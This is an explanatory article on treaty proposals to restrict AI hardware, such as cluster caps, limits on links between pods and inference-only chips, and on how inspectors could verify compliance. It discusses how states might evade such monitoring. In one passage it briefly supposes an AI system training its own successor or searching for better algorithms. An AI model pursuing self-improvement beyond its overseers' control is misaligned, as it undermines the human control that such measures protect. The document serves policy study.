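# Treaty proposals that permit only capped or inference-only AI hardware, and their critics

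## How training and serving use hardware differently

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would let states keep running their existing AI models but deny them the hardware to train more powerful ones. Their proponents fear that further advances could end in catastrophe, and they focus on hardware because it is the part of AI that inspectors can find and count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that data and algorithms spread easily around the world, whereas chips are physical goods made by a few companies. Some proposals would limit the number of chips an operator may link together, while others would restrict the speed of the links between groups of chips or the design of the chips. Critics answer that developers could still train under such limits, that AI would keep improving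 by other routes, or that states would reject the agreement. The debate starts from the fact that training a model and running one use hardware differently.

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters. Its first and largest stage, pretraining, adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates attempts at a task, the developer's software scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the parameters change. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing the parameters. Serving is inference for users at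 scale.

### Chips, pods and clusters

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, so both run on accelerators, processors built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Data centres connect accelerators in groups with fast links and join the groups with slower ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Eight chips share a server, or node, and exchange data inside it at 200 GB per second in each direction. Each chip reaches other servers through a network card that carries 50 GB per second. Newer machines have larger groups and faster links within them. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, joins 72 chips at 900 GB per second.

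For treaty purposes, a pod is a small group of accelerators, joined by very fast links, that can hold one copy of a large model. A cluster is a larger installation that networks many pods together. Usage varies, and *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses "pod" to mean 8,960 of Google's chips.

Engineers spread a single copy of a large model over many chips partly because it does not fit on one. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 GB at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, for years the industry's standard chip, holds 80 GB, so a copy needs at least nine H100s, before counting memory for the conversations in progress. *DeepSeek R1*, a setup guide for the widely used serving program vLLM, lists eight H200 chips, which have more memory each. Training takes more memory because the chips must also store running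 statistics about every parameter. *How To Scale Your Model* counts ten bytes per parameter for a common training method, which comes to 6.7 TB, or 84 H100s, for a model of R1's size.

Faster serving requires even more chips. DeepSeek's models divide most of their parameters into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active at a time, according to vLLM. The experts sit on different chips, and each token must travel to the right ones and back at layer after layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that ordinary network cards would limit a serving system to 67 tokens per second per user, while links like those of the NVL72 would allow about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical ceilings that leave out much of the computing time, but they still show that faster links allow faster serving. DeepSeek itself uses groups of 32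 chips to process prompts and 144 to generate answers, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that about ten chips could hold the best models of that year and that efficiency gains continue up to a pod of perhaps 128.

A copy of a model spans at least as many chips in training as in serving. Meta used 128 H100s per copy for most of the pretraining of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout that splits the model's layers into 16 successive stages and spreads each stage's experts over 64 chips, which works out to 1,024 chips per copy. Traffic within a copy is heavy in both training and serving, so a rule that slowed every link would cripple both. Training and serving differ in the traffic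 between copies.

### One step of data-parallel training

To get through a very large body of text in weeks instead of decades, developers run many copies of the model at once and give each copy different text. This is data-parallel training. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides training on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. With many copies a further stage comes in before the update:

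1. In the forward pass, each copy runs its share of the text through the model and produces predictions. The copies exchange nothing at this stage.
2. In the backward pass, each copy works back from its errors and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates which way, and how strongly, to change that parameter so as to reduce the error.
3. In the exchange, all the copies pool their gradients and each receives the average. Engineers call this an all-reduce.
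4. In the update, each copy adjusts its parameters with the averaged gradients. Since every copy started with the same parameters and applied the same average, all remain identical, as Hugging Face's *DDP* explains, and the next step can begin.

The exchange is the expensive part for a network. There is one gradient for each parameter, so its size depends on the size of the model, and it stays the same however little text each copy processed. Without it the copies would drift apart into separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. (Low-communication training methods, which let groups of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges, try to limit that drift.)

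Serving needs only forward passes. Each copy of the model receives a prompt and generates an answer one token at a time, using parameters that no longer change. The answer does not depend on any other copy, so an operator could run a thousand copies in a thousand buildings. Only the text of prompts and answers has to cross the boundary of the pod, and it amounts to very little data.

### How large the difference is

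Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate a pod's traffic during training and serving for DeepSeek-R1. In training, 671 billion gradients at two bytes each make 1.34 TB per step. Each pod sends and receives that much, for a total of 2.68 TB. If a step lasts 10 seconds, which they offer as a reasonable order of magnitude, the pod's traffic averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second (they print 2.6 × 10^11). For serving, they assume a pod of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which gives about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second. Training traffic is thus about 190,000 times serving traffic.

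By the same numbers, if a treaty capped the link between pods at 1.4 MB per second in each direction, serving could continue at full speed. But a single exchange of gradients, which ordinary training repeats at every step, would take almost 11 days.

Scher and Thiergart had made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The two estimates differ, though they are not independent, since Scher supervised the later work. The table counts traffic in one direction only, so its first ratio is half the one above.

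| | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
| Pod | 72 chips | 128 chips |
| Gradients per step | 1,342 GB | 812 GB |
| Length of a step | 10 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Training traffic | 134 GB per second | 131 GB per second |
| Serving speed per chip | 10,000 tokens per second | about 310 tokens per second |
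| Serving traffic | 1.4 MB per second | 85 KB per second |
| Training to serving | about 93,000 to 1 | about 1.5 million to 1 |

The training traffic is almost the same in both. The ratio shrank because Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume much faster serving, which sends more tokens per second across the pod's boundary. Their 10,000 is on the high side for actual systems. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported throughput on 96 H100s that works out to about 6,500 input tokens and 2,800 output tokens per second per chip. Larger models raise the ratio. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which SemiAnalysis tested on 72-chip racks in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its gradients would come to 3.2 TB per step, while a token still takes about two bytes.

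Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference, using two linked servers with two older Nvidia A100 chips each. They trained a language model across the servers and then served one. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB per second during training and stayed around 10 KB per second during serving, apart from brief spikes. That ratio, 100,000 to 1, is close to the calculated one, but the agreement is weak evidence because serving traffic depends on how many requests the experimenters chose to send, and four chips running small models differ greatly from a frontier cluster.

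Some of the calculation's simplifications matter more than its round numbers. Its two-byte gradients favour a would-be violator. DeepSeek kept V3's gradients at higher precision, and *Memory*, an essay on the model's training, gives the figure as four bytes each, which would double the traffic. The calculation also assumes that each pod holds a whole training copy. A developer could instead split one copy across several pods, which would then have to pass along the model's intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart put that traffic at a thousand or more times the traffic of the tokens themselves, a much narrower margin than the one for gradients.

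The estimate also omits some of the traffic that serving requires. An operator has to load a model onto a pod before serving it, and at the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for illustration, 125 KB per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They would therefore allow short periods of fast traffic, for instance once every 48 hours. The KV cache is a harder problem. It holds the stored intermediate results for a conversation, which the chips need each time the model produces a token. Zhao and colleagues put it at about 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, some 35,000 times the two bytes of the token itself, and most other large models need several times more. The cache doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays inside the pod, but it matters a great deal in disaggregated serving, where one group of chips processes the prompt and sends the cache to another group that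 generates the answer.

Finally, the estimate describes pretraining that updates every parameter. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, and exchanging gradients is a small part. A method called LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it has much less to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both for later research and acknowledge that interconnect limits may not work against these methods.

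### Units of computing

Any rule about hardware needs units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of hardware. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ as distance does from speed.

How To Scale Your Model estimates how long it would take to train Llama 3 70B. Training took about six operations per parameter for each token of text, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. A Google TPU v5p chip can perform 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate assumes they reach half that speed. At that rate, 18,823 chips would finish the run in about 17 days.

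Because chips differ so much in speed, policy writers often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing capacity. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the 18,823 TPUs come to roughly 8,600 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, to comply with export rules. According to Zhao and colleagues, its fast links run at 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900, and it is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. An H800 therefore still counts as one H100-equivalent, despite having less than half the link speed.

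Treaty drafters can base a rule on the difference between training and serving in three ways. A cluster cap limits how many chips, or how much computing capacity or memory, an operator may network together, allowing enough to run existing models but too little to train new frontier ones. An interconnect limit caps the data rate between pods, but not within them, at a level high enough for tokens but far too low for gradients. An inference-only rule permits only chips whose design makes training frontier models impractical, however many an operator links together.

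## The case for capping clusters and the links between them

The most complete draft of a cluster cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its members would keep the AI they already have but stop all work towards superintelligence, defined there as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

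The draft regulates AI by the amount of computation used in training, for reasons given in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Ideally a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, but developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate the computation before training begins. Computation roughly tracks capability, and large amounts of it require chips that inspectors can count. The agreement therefore limits the hardware that anyone may run unobserved and allows inspectors to slow the links between the chips they do observe.

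### The limits on training

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, give the coalition's technical body supervised access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

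Under the draft agreement, anyone may keep running a model that predates it, whatever the model's size, but may not train it further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many. Nobody can recall those weights, so the draft is meant to prevent only large modifications. Its definition of a training run covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers cannot avoid the limits by relabeling a run. The technical body can make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

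Developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs around a million dollars, and grants that current models above it are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns the treaty. It argues for such low limits because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible driver brakes. The limits also have to allow for delay, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after its proposal, by which time a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a better model.

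The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an arms control precedent for setting limits below existing levels. It made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI draft also provides for changes to its numbers. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could revise them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

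### Sixteen chips without an inspector

Article V gives states a way to check compliance with the limit on training, which would mean little otherwise. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s (15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 1,280 GB). The memory test makes it harder to spread a covert run over many small clusters. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner networks them to work on a job together. The 25-gigabit threshold is above the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so it does not affect ordinary users. The third criterion covers owners who place servers far apart and join them by slower links.

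One NVL72 rack is a covered cluster, and so are three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and fall just outside the rule.

States would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into facilities they declare to the coalition. They would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition certified their destruction.

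The limit for unmonitored hardware is therefore sixteen chips. The agreement does not set a maximum number of chips for serving models. A company with 100,000 accelerators could keep serving an existing chatbot from the same building, and would still own the chips, as long as it declared the cluster and accepted monitoring. Scher and colleagues name existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

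Below the threshold, owners may run any model they like, including some large ones, without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s can hold DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter with about 600 GB left for conversations, though the larger V4 Pro would not fit.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as a compromise. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists will not exceed the threshold by accident. Some researchers will exceed it, since 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A lower threshold would catch more covert training but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that states could easily find data centres of 100,000 chips and could probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They say the coalition may still have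 to lower the threshold to eight. Elsewhere MIRI concedes that states probably could not reliably monitor clusters even at 16. The threshold would still give police and inspectors a legal basis for acting on a cluster they found, but it could not assure one government that another had no hidden chips.

Under Article VI, the coalition would keep the registers current by tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility, and would halt production at any plant where tracking is not feasible. The industry's concentration makes this plausible. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines they require, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Scher and colleagues caution that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Chip sales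 between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. The two could also limit yearly production to keep any state from stockpiling.

### The arithmetic of the cap

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If they reach half that speed in training, or 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second, they would take between 14 and 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP.

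Scher and colleagues give half that time, 7.3 days, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which lets an H100 perform twice as many operations per second. Their draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer who uses them also reaches the legal limits twice as fast.

| Training computation | Significance | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run | 15 days | 7 days |
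| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Roughly the largest runs of 2025 | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could thus take only a week or two to train a model large enough to require a report. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. A model of the banned size would take years to train, and MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be discovered.

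The weakest limit in the table is the one on further training of older models. Someone with a copy of a published model could exceed it in ten weeks to five months, using only hardware that the agreement doesn't cover. Memory restricts the size of the models they could train this way. At ten bytes per parameter, 16 H100s can train a model of at most 128 billion parameters, which is just enough for gpt-oss-120B but too small for DeepSeek-R1. Methods such as LoRA need less memory and would allow larger models.

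### Whether the line is too low

The last row of the table supports the objection that the cap is far stricter than it has to be. A covert developer with 16 chips would need 2,000 years to match the largest runs of 2025, and those runs have not caused a catastrophe. If a government wanted to keep such runs 50 years out of reach, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms, it could let unmonitored clusters grow to about 64 H100s. Fewer university labs would then have to give up control of their machines, and inspectors would have fewer and larger clusters to look for.

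The objection rests on comparing the cap with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the agreement bans training at 10^24, 500 times less. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10^24 in one year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. A developer could plausibly hide a run of that length, so allowing clusters of that size would undermine the ban. Most of the disagreement about the cluster is therefore about the threshold at which training should be banned.

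On that question, Scher and colleagues rely on the pace of algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, the tenfold allowance in the objection would last about two years. Within six years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes 5 × 10^26 today, and 16 chips could reach that ability in four years instead of 2,000. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven. For this reason, beyond limiting training, their Article VIII also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and training across scattered sites.

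The research restrictions complicate the case for a low threshold. If they succeeded, algorithms would largely stop improving once the agreement took effect, and 16 chips would remain about as harmless as they were on the first day. The main reason for a low threshold would then be uncertainty about how much computation is dangerous. If the restrictions failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering the threshold, eventually to levels that MIRI doubts anyone could enforce. The case for 16 chips is strongest if research slows but some continues in secret, because a margin of several hundredfold would then give states years to notice.

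### How other proposals draw the line

Other drafters would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement on AI. Four set numerical limits: the MIRI agreement and three 2025 proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Miotti had earlier worked on a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, whose main provision banned developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation.

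The table below converts the limits to H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The second row shows how many chips, running at half speed for 100 days, would reach the amount of training compute that each proposal bans.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | 230 | 2,300 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
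| Licence or monitoring for training above | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on hardware above | no figure | no figure | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| Licence or monitoring for hardware above | 16 H100s | no figure | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
| Limits on bandwidth or latency | yes | yes | no | yes |

The H100 counts are approximate. They assume 16-bit arithmetic. If the drafters meant 8-bit operations, every figure that comes from a FLOP or FLOP/s limit would halve.

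*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's proposal both ban training at 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of the largest runs of 2025, which leaves licensed developers room to go a little further. But the hardware limits in *A Narrow Path* are a tenth of Aguirre's. Under Aguirre's proposal, the largest legal cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months, so the training ban is the main constraint. *A Narrow Path* caps clusters at 10,000 chips, which complete only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Reaching the training limit would take over six years, so the hardware cap would stop a developer long before the training ban did. The lower tiers differ in the same way. The largest cluster allowed without a licence would take about eight months to reach the size at which training requires one under Aguirre's limits, and more than six years under those of *A Narrow Path*.

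The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest of the four on training but sets no upper limit on hardware. It allows a serving cluster of any size and relies on inspectors to make sure it only serves models. A cap on FLOP/s applies whether a cluster trains or serves, so a ceiling of 10,000 H100s, taken at face value, would prevent an operator from building a larger cluster even to serve an old model.

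### Limits on the links

That places a heavy burden on the inspectors, because declaring the chips does not show what they are being used for. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, all legally serving a chatbot, has enough computing power to perform a banned 10^24 FLOP run in under six hours and to match the largest runs of 2025 in under four months.

Article VII of the MIRI draft gives inspectors several ways to check how chips are being used. They could station people on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or ask operators to declare their workloads and then rerun a sample. They could also restrict the hardware. Article VII of a related draft treaty, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an international agency limit bandwidth and latency between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited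 training". The MIRI version repeats the clause almost word for word and gives the power to the coalition's technical body. Both texts also allow limits on computing speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision. Neither sets a figure for the limits on links between chips. The MIRI draft's figure of 25 gigabits per second only helps decide which chips count as one cluster, and it is 25,000 times the limit between pods that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration.

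The idea of controlling AI through the links between chips came out of the debate on export controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked for technical features that would allow exporters to sell chips that American rules would otherwise restrict. One was the fixed set, a group of chips that have fast links to each other but cannot easily connect to chips outside the group. Each set would work well by itself, but a buyer could not combine hundreds of them into a training cluster.

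Scher and Thiergart, who credit Kulp and colleagues with the earlier discussion, adapted the approach for treaty inspectors by proposing a limit on traffic between pods. A manufacturer would build the fixed set into the product it sells, but the limit on traffic could apply to chips already in data centres. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Supporters regard limits on the links between clusters as especially promising because inspectors need physical access to the machines but not to the code, so the operator does not have to reveal its model's weights or its users' conversations. Rerunning a rival's workloads, by contrast, requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Guessing a chip's activity from its power consumption is less intrusive, but a capable government could probably disguise the signal. Secrecy matters most at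 military and intelligence sites, where the MIRI draft allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors and more automated checks.

An inspector would mostly compare the register with the equipment. The register lists the chips and their interconnects, so an inspector could count the chips in each pod, follow the cables that leave it, and confirm that the network equipment at its edge cannot carry more than the agreed rate. Cameras and traffic meters would then monitor for new cables. Scher and Thiergart would allow short bursts of fast traffic for loading models, which makes inspection harder. The equipment at the edge must then have a fast setting, and inspectors have to trust the meter that records when the operator uses it, as well as checking the cables.

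Hardware might eventually enforce the limits itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit next to an AI chip and control which other chips it can communicate with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues adopted a more cautious estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a state that fears getting caught, and knew of no significant progress towards them. Until such mechanisms exist, they believe states will need either to inspect chips continuously on site or to keep them idle.

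Both papers acknowledge that the method depends on how developers train models today. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could allow several data centres, each with 5,000 chips for example, to carry out a large run together, and that a state that wanted to cheat would probably choose that route. The MIRI agreement would therefore ban research into such methods, which would slow their improvement but leave the methods already published available.

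Slower links also do not prevent harmful uses of the models that operators are still allowed to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. They warn that if AI became more capable before an agreement took effect, monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, because inspectors would have to examine what models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

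A stricter treaty could avoid much of this by destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them. A state trying to break out would then have to rebuild the industry first, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. They rejected this option because they believe states can track chips and verify their use, and because the machines are valuable. Only members could own AI chips, which gives other states a reason to join. They admit that the balance may be wrong. As a safeguard, Article VII would require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

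## The case for making only chips that cannot train

The MIRI draft would leave training-capable chips in declared data centres and rely on inspectors to monitor their use. The "hardwired pause" would rely less on inspection by gradually replacing those chips with ones that cannot practically train a frontier model. More than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at Berkeley, summarised it in a newspaper op-ed, published in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in English as Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Fithian and Holliday also explained the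 plan in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Holliday calls the plan a template that governments could adapt. It is meant to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers from training new models for about ten years. The group studied a scenario in which the United States and China both want to pause, but each will pause only if it can verify that the other is doing the same.

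### From today's chips to inference-only ones

The plan would first halt production of chips that can train AI models. These include the Nvidia chips in Stargate, the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Eichengreen and colleagues would support the halt with controls on chip sales, advanced lithography machines and rare earths. The MIRI draft would let production continue wherever inspectors can track the chips, so the number of chips they must monitor could keep growing.

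If factories made only inference-only chips, people could go on using existing models, and states would keep the economic benefits of AI services. Holliday says these chips would make training impractical for anyone, including an AI system trying to train its own successor. That would rule out self-improvement through training, but a model running on inference-only chips could still search for better algorithms, which someone could then use on training-capable hardware elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that inspectors would have to make sure capable models were not doing restricted research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident of this only if they monitored nearly all the relevant clusters.

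Inference-only chips would take time to reach mass production. Until then, governments would have to register the vast majority of existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks they could find the chips because making, selling and claiming tax deductions for expensive equipment all leave records. He argues that an American company that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to avoid losing a large tax saving. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, $10 million buys about 320 of them.

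Tax records would help a government find chips that private companies own. They would do less to reassure other governments, since a state hiding its own chips could also hide the records. Foreign inspectors would have to rely more on the records of manufacturers and sellers in other countries.

Fithian says that researchers are still developing the tools to verify how owners use the registered chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even the suspicion that a state could defeat the monitoring might undermine an agreement. States might then demand full visibility into one another's workloads or, as a last resort, switch their chips off, which would end the economic benefits of inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler stopgap: the government would require companies to use all their computing capacity for inference. This would need no new hardware,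 but the chips could return to training as soon as a company or government changed its mind.

Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, states would phase out the older ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why this matters by examining Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing capacity would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed training would need less and less time to advance.

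The hardwired pause would shrink the stock of training-capable chips. Breaking out would take longer every year unless the computation needed for training fell faster than the number of chips. If better algorithms cut that computation to a third each year, as MIRI estimates they have in recent years, states would have to retire two-thirds of the remaining chips annually to keep the breakout time constant.

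Some research would still need training-capable chips. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that, with enough cooperation, states could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use these chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would reduce the pause's harm to science, but their overseers would have to watch for both banned training runs and research that made frontier training cheaper.

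### What would make a chip inference-only

Most chips that companies sell for inference can also train. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips first for high-volume inference and second to GPUs for frontier training. A treaty would therefore have to specify what a permitted chip must be unable to do, rather than permit whatever the industry markets as an inference chip. Holliday's general answer is that the chip would restrict certain operations that training requires.

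Designers could make training harder by removing high-precision arithmetic from a chip. They would have to keep matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, because running a finished model depends on it too. Training makes many small changes to each parameter, and a coarse number format rounds many of them away, whereas a finished model often runs well with coarser numbers. But developers already do much of their training arithmetic in 8 bits, so designers might have to limit a chip to as few as 4 bits to make training difficult. Some models could be less accurate when run at that precision.

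Software could also get around a limit on precision by building a high-precision multiplication from low-precision ones. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes four 8-bit multiplications or sixteen 4-bit ones, plus some additions. If all the arithmetic in a training run had to be done this way on 4-bit chips, a run that takes 100,000 chips would take at least 1.6 million. Low precision would therefore make a violation much more expensive, but not impossible.

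Limited memory would have a similar effect. GPUs keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Some newer chips keep them in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. According to AI Central's *Cerebras*, SRAM is much faster but takes up far more space and costs far more per gigabyte. The American company Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. The table shows how many of these chips would be needed to hold one copy of each model, at one byte per parameter for serving and ten for training. The last column shows how many chips the size of Taalas's HC1, described below, each model's parameters would fill.

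| Model | Parameters | 44 GB chips to serve | 44 GB chips to train | HC1-sized chips to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 10 | 93 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 16 | 153 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 37 | 364 | 200 |

Small on-chip memory does not by itself make a chip inference-only. AI Central's *Hardwired*, for example, describes the Cerebras chip as able to run training workloads. Training takes about ten times as many chips as serving, but this is a real but modest obstacle for an operator that already owns thousands. The operator could also attach external memory, unless the design prevented it.

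A manufacturer could also build limits into a chip's links to other chips, as in the fixed set that RAND's researchers proposed. These limits would interfere with the industry's current move toward serving models on two kinds of hardware, one with high arithmetic capacity to process the prompt and one with fast memory to generate the answer. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several partnerships building this kind of disaggregated serving. Nvidia, for example, bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion and now pairs its own GPUs with Groq's SRAM chips.

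Hardware that processes prompts is harder for a treaty to restrict than hardware that generates responses, because processing a long prompt resembles the forward pass in training and runs best on the same kind of chip. AMD's Helios rack, which handles prompts in a partnership with Cerebras, has 72 chips and 31 TB of HBM. At ten bytes per parameter, a training copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill only about half of that memory. An inference-only rule would have to restrict such racks in some other way or push operators towards chips less suited to long prompts.

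Holliday suggests that the chip could instead run only models approved as meeting safety standards. In one possible version, the treaty body would sign each approved model with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before loading the weights. Operators could switch between approved models without buying new hardware, and the body could approve a corrected version if it found a fault in one. However, the processor might still be capable of training, and its owner would have years of physical access in which to try to bypass this check.

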